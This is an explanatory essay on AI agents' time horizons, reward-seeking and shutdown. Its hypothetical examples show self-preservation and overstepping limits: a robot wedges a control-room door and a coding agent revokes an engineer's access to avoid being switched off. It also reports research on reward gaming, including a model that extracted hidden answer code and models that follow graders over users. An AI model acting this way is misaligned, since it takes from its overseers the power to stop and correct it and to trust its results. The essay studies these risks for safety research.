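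The test could even do harm. If developers keep discarding or retraining models that give themselves the maximum reward, they may end up with one that holds back in order to survive. Redwood Research regards this as a main route to misalignment that developers can't easily remove. This is compatible with Carlsmith's view that selection by researchers is weak, because a few rounds of selection could pick out a model that already had a long-term goal, although they couldn't create such a goal from nothing.

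The agents in this analysis are idealised, and Redwood Research expects real models to have mixed motives. A model that mostly wants reward now and cares slightly about the long term won't sacrifice much reward to protect its shutdown button. But if it can protect the button without losing any reward, that slight concern is enough to make it do so, as it was for the robot with the empty crate.

### Rewards that arrive late

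A short episode doesn't guarantee a short horizon in calendar time either, since an agent that wants a high score for the current episode may not care when it receives the score. Alex Mallen, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis, discussed this in a February 2026 essay, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* In later work, Redwood Research warns that outsiders might be able to influence such agents with remote incentives, without getting into the developer's systems. It also speculates that agents hoping for a reward from a future AI might behave like schemers.

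Developers can't tell from ordinary training whether an agent would respond to late rewards, because the reward for an episode normally comes soon after it. An agent that wants the reward promptly will therefore behave the same way in training as one that wants it at any time. Developers would have to offer rewards at different delays to find out which they had trained.

### Evidence from trained models

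Recent experiments give more evidence about what trained models seek than about how far ahead they look. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a run of reinforcement learning without safety training. It tested whether the model would do what it believed its grader rewarded, even when its users or developers wanted something else.

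They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the longer way. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote loops the way its supposed graders rewarded, the model was following graders' preferences over the other authority's. The difference between the copies tended to be larger in later versions. It stayed small when the invented articles described a disagreement between two authorities other than graders.

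The late version's honesty also depended more on its beliefs about grading. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then couldn't complete its task without it. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or completing the task.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by applying it to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, before and after Redwood Research had trained it to cheat for reward. The difference between the copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find the effect.

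None of this measures the model's horizon. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The first could be entirely short-sighted, while the second would have to care about what happens after the grading. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the team, says that the case for expecting models to resist correction during training is strongest for the second kind. So the experiment leaves open what matters most for shutdown, which is whether the model cares about what happens after the grading.

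A few examples of models' recorded reasoning bear on their horizons. In one that OpenAI published, from a test about falsifying a survey, a model tried to work out which answer would earn the highest reward and added that "we only care about grade for this conversation". That is what you would expect from an agent that cared only about the current episode, but it is a single remark, and models don't always report their reasons accurately.

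The model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers effects beyond the current episode. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe finding this in transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, a safety lab. The model occasionally considered that developers might use its output for training. It reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. In deciding how to act, it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

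This is the most direct evidence so far that a trained model can reason about what happens after its episode ends and let that affect its choice. It doesn't show that the model has a long-term goal for which it would give up reward. From its reasoning, the goals it was protecting also seemed to be the ones it thought its developers wanted. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended.

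Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to reason at length about how people would grade it. If they are right, short-term reward alone led to long-term reasoning. To predict its grade, the model had to understand the training process, including the fact that each grade changes how it will act later. But a model could understand this and still care only about the present, so any concern for the future would need another explanation.

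A theory of which traits spread during training might provide an answer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework that splits the change in how common a trait is into the parts caused by each training pressure. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

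That prediction also concerns what a model seeks. "Get a high reward in this episode" works in every environment, but so does "get high rewards for as long as possible", if the agent never has to choose between them. To apply the framework to horizons, researchers could treat the willingness to give up reward now for reward in a later episode as a trait, and measure how common it is at each stage of training. They would have to include episodes that offer that choice, because otherwise the trait would have no effect on the score.

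## How much useful work needs a patient agent?

Even if developers learn to give an agent a short horizon, they may not want to. Thornley's case against impatience depends on the premise that less patient agents are generally less useful. This is plausible for an agent working alone on a project that needs investment. But "long-term work" can mean work that takes a long time, work that needs planning far ahead, or work that needs an agent that cares about the distant future, and only the last needs much patience.

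### Long tasks, long plans and long-term goals

A robot can sort parcels for a year without foresight, because it can deal with each parcel separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, doesn't count this kind of work as a long task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

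Debugging of that kind needs planning, but an agent can plan a long way ahead without caring about the distant result. Carlsmith imagines asking an AI how to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. The AI cares only about whether you reward the plan or next step it gives you now. If you can recognise good steps, even ones you couldn't think of yourself, the AI does best by planning a year ahead and suggesting steps that really lead to the money.

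An agent can also care about a fairly short period and still have plenty of time to cause trouble. Suppose a company gives a coding agent a large repair at nine in the morning and scores it at five on whether the new code passes its tests. The agent cares about that score and nothing later, so it is time-bounded. It starts by rewriting the database code, which will break the rest of the system until the afternoon.

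At half past nine, an engineer sees the broken system and considers switching the agent off. The agent expects an 80% chance of passing the tests if nobody interrupts it, and a 10% chance that somebody will, so its overall chance is 72%. Spending ten minutes revoking the engineer's access would remove the risk of interruption and raise its chance of finishing in time to 79%. The agent has nothing more to gain once the tests pass and its score is safe.

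Discounting wouldn't prevent this. The agent's only reward comes at five, so any γ above zero scales the value of both plans by the same factor, and it has no reward to give up in the morning. For impatience to help, developers would have to reward partial progress during the day, so that the agent lost ten minutes of reward by spending ten minutes on the engineer's access.

### What the measurements of task length show

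METR's "time horizon" measures task difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, and METR finds AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. It also doesn't measure how far into the future the model's goals extend.

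The figures have risen quickly. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. METR's latest results are in a November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A model five times faster than a person would finish a forty-hour week of work in eight hours, the length of the coding agent's working day.

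The exact numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier test suite take people 16 hours or more. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

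The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A large systematic error in those times could still move each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

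Ordinary work is harder for these models than METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' tasks. He estimates horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. If Naam's figures are roughly right, developers could put a one-hour deadline on much of today's reliable AI work and lose very little.

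The models also do worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, although Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason: reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Agents that care about distant results seem most useful for this kind of work, but it is also where developers have the most trouble rewarding them for achieving those results.

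The software tasks behind METR's chart end with an automatic check, so an agent that cares about nothing after the check could do all of them. The growth in time horizons therefore doesn't show that useful agents must care about the distant future. It does suggest that developers will want agents with longer episodes, and an agent with a longer episode has more to lose if someone switches it off.

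### Why developers may want long-term goals anyway

Carlsmith expects strong demand for AIs that pursue goals such as making a company as profitable as possible in a year. He also thinks that safety training already pushes models to care about long-term consequences. A developer training a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. People also care about a task's long-term effects, such as those on drinking water, and want AI to take them into account.

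This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to make agents safe by making them short-sighted. The coding agent with a five o'clock deadline has no reason of its own to avoid a shortcut that will corrupt customer records next month. Someone else has to watch for such damage, and Carlsmith suggests that people could do this by thinking through the long-term effects of what the AI does or proposes.

Carlsmith doubts that the most important safety research needs agents with long-term goals. Models could write papers, run short experiments, find bugs and test security while people and other AIs judge the results soon afterwards. Some researchers reply that safety will eventually require a long and difficult project that people can't carry out themselves, and that this will take a superhuman agent that wants the project to succeed. Carlsmith answers them with his billion-dollar example. People may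 be able to check a plan they couldn't have produced, in which case a short-sighted AI can supply it.

The answer works only to the extent that people can check the AI's work. Many business plans look sensible for months before they fail, and Carlsmith grants that some of the tasks that matter most may be too hard to supervise. He points out that the failure would be milder, because an AI that wants approval today would produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for taking over. He also grants that a short-sighted but powerful agent may be fairly easy to turn into a dangerous long-term one, and that using short-sighted agents may not be competitive with training long-term agents directly. He thinks people might well train long-term agents even where they don't need them.

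### Splitting long projects into bounded tasks

Another way to get long-term work from short-sighted agents is to divide it into short tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of a single agent with goals of its own. For example, separate services could design a part, test it and write its manual. Dalrymple has a similar use in mind for his shutdown timer. He thinks the ability to delegate short subtasks safely would be useful in larger schemes, though he accepts that an agent with a deadline is useful only for tasks with a deadline.

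Somebody or something still has to maintain the long-term plan. Suppose a company wants to replace its warehouse software over six months and divides the project into 120 one-day tasks.

If a human manager holds the plan, reads each day's results and sets the next day's task, no agent has a reason to protect its shutdown button beyond the end of the day. But the manager can read only a limited amount, and METR's definition of a long task suggests that the work won't divide neatly, because each agent has to learn what the previous ones tried. Shorter deadlines are safer, but they slow the project because agents spend a larger share of their time catching up. If catching up takes half an hour, agents that run for eight hours lose about 6% of their time, and agents that run for one hour lose half of it.

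If the company gives the plan to an AI that wants the project finished in six months, that planner is a patient agent and has a reason to keep itself running. The one-day deadlines on the other agents offer little protection, because the planner could tell one of them to change who has access to the control room, and the agent would do it as its task for the day. The company could instead reward the planner each day for a plan that people approve, as in Carlsmith's example, but its plans would then be limited by what people can judge, which also limits MONA's performance.

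The plan could also be kept in a file that each day's agent reads and updates. No agent would care about the sixth month, yet the series of agents could behave much like one patient agent, because each is rewarded for following the file. If the file includes an instruction to keep the new system running at all times, an agent might treat a shutdown as a fault and try to prevent it. People can read a file more easily than a goal inside a neural network, but they would have to check it for instructions that affect the shutdown button, including ones that look harmless.

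Splitting therefore weakens the premise that patience limits usefulness, because a project can need patience even if none of the agents working on it do. The patience must then come from outside those agents, and splitting makes the project safer only if the source is people, or a plan that people actually check.

### Keeping patience and dropping Completeness

Thornley's own solution leaves the agent patient. His Third Theorem shows that patient agents will give something up to manipulate the shutdown button, but it also assumes Completeness, and he would rather drop that assumption than patience. He proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning trajectories in which the button is pressed at the same time. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, even if either one is improved.

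Suppose that the sorting robot can sort a parcel this minute or spend the minute wedging the control-room door. Wedging the door cuts the chance of a press at the end of the minute from 50% to 10%. If nobody presses the button then, the robot will have 100 more minutes of work. It will sort this many parcels:

| Action | Button pressed after this minute | Button pressed 100 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
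| Leave the door alone | 1 | 101 |
| Wedge the door | 0 | 100 |

An ordinary robot wedges the door because that gives it 90 parcels on average instead of 51. Thornley's robot compares the two actions one column at a time. It leaves the door alone because that gives it one more parcel in each column, and it would do the same even if it had a million minutes of work ahead.

Some choices are worse if the robot is shut down early but better if it is shut down late. Repairing a conveyor belt, for example, loses a parcel now and helps only if the robot is still running later. For these cases, Thornley wants the agent to ignore how its actions change the probability of each shutdown time. The robot can then repair the belt as though it could not affect when it is shut down.

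Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave in this way in 2026, in work that Thorstad describes. Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can step on a button that makes the game longer. The training reward encourages an agent to vary the length of its games while collecting as many coins as it can in each. The researchers then measure two things:

- Neutrality is how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one.
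- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over its games.

The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. This is encouraging evidence that the training works in small games, but an agent that chooses evenly between game lengths on a grid may still have preferences about its shutdown in other settings.

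Thorstad objects that an agent can score full marks on this measure of usefulness and still miss many coins. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a game of two timesteps, or step on the button to lengthen the game to five timesteps and collect two coins. An ordinary agent always lengthens the game and gets two coins. A neutral agent lengthens it half the time and averages 1.5, but both score full marks for Usefulness. If the longer game held 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and miss nearly half of them. The number of missed coins can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the average number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

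He compares the neutral agent to a person who decides not to pay tax because, whether or not he goes to jail for it, he would rather have kept the money. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that stepping on the button gets it a longer game.

The comparison is accurate, but the agent is designed to make the taxpayer's mistake, because people want it to ignore its influence over when they switch it off. The lost coins matter when the longer game would have been harmless, as it is on the grid. When the agent could continue only by keeping a supervisor away from the button, she was prepared to do without the lost work.

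How often the harmless cases arise depends on how we define the length of a trajectory. If a trajectory ends only when somebody presses the shutdown button, a robot can still prefer charging its battery to letting it run flat, because charging doesn't affect when the button is pressed. If any kind of stopping ends a trajectory, including a flat battery, the robot might let its battery run flat half the time.

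In theory, an agent with same-length preferences seems able to do more useful work than an impatient one. An impatient agent does worse at anything that needs investment, whereas Thornley's agent does worse only where it could have changed the time of its own shutdown. However, Thornley's agent might still block the door by chance if doing so took no time or effort, like the robot with γ = 0.

### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

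If developers are likely to build patient agents whether or not they need them, governments could restrict such agents. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed banning developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning systems designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it would better serve a goal over a long period. They also proposed strict controls on the resources needed to build these systems.

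They proposed a ban instead of a testing requirement because tests can't establish that such an agent is safe. A capable enough agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape human control would itself be dangerous.

The definition would probably leave out the coding agent with a five o'clock deadline, even though that agent had a reason to lock out an engineer. It might cover Carlsmith's adviser, which compares plans by their results a year from now but wants only today's reward. Regulators would also struggle to tell how far into the future an agent cares about results. They can inspect how long its training episodes were and when its rewards arrived, but a model trained on short episodes can still end up with long-term goals. A limit on episode length would be easier to enforce but would miss some of the agents the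 proposal is meant to cover.

The best-known AI laws passed since then, the European Union's AI Act (2024) and California's law on frontier AI (2025), pick out the most powerful models largely by the computing power used to train them, and require their developers to assess and report on risks. Neither law restricts an agent because of how far ahead it plans. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes a little closer, since it lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for serious risks.

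Bengio has also tried to make such agents less necessary. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. People could use its answers in long-term plans, but they would have to make and carry out those plans themselves, or check plans made by other AIs.
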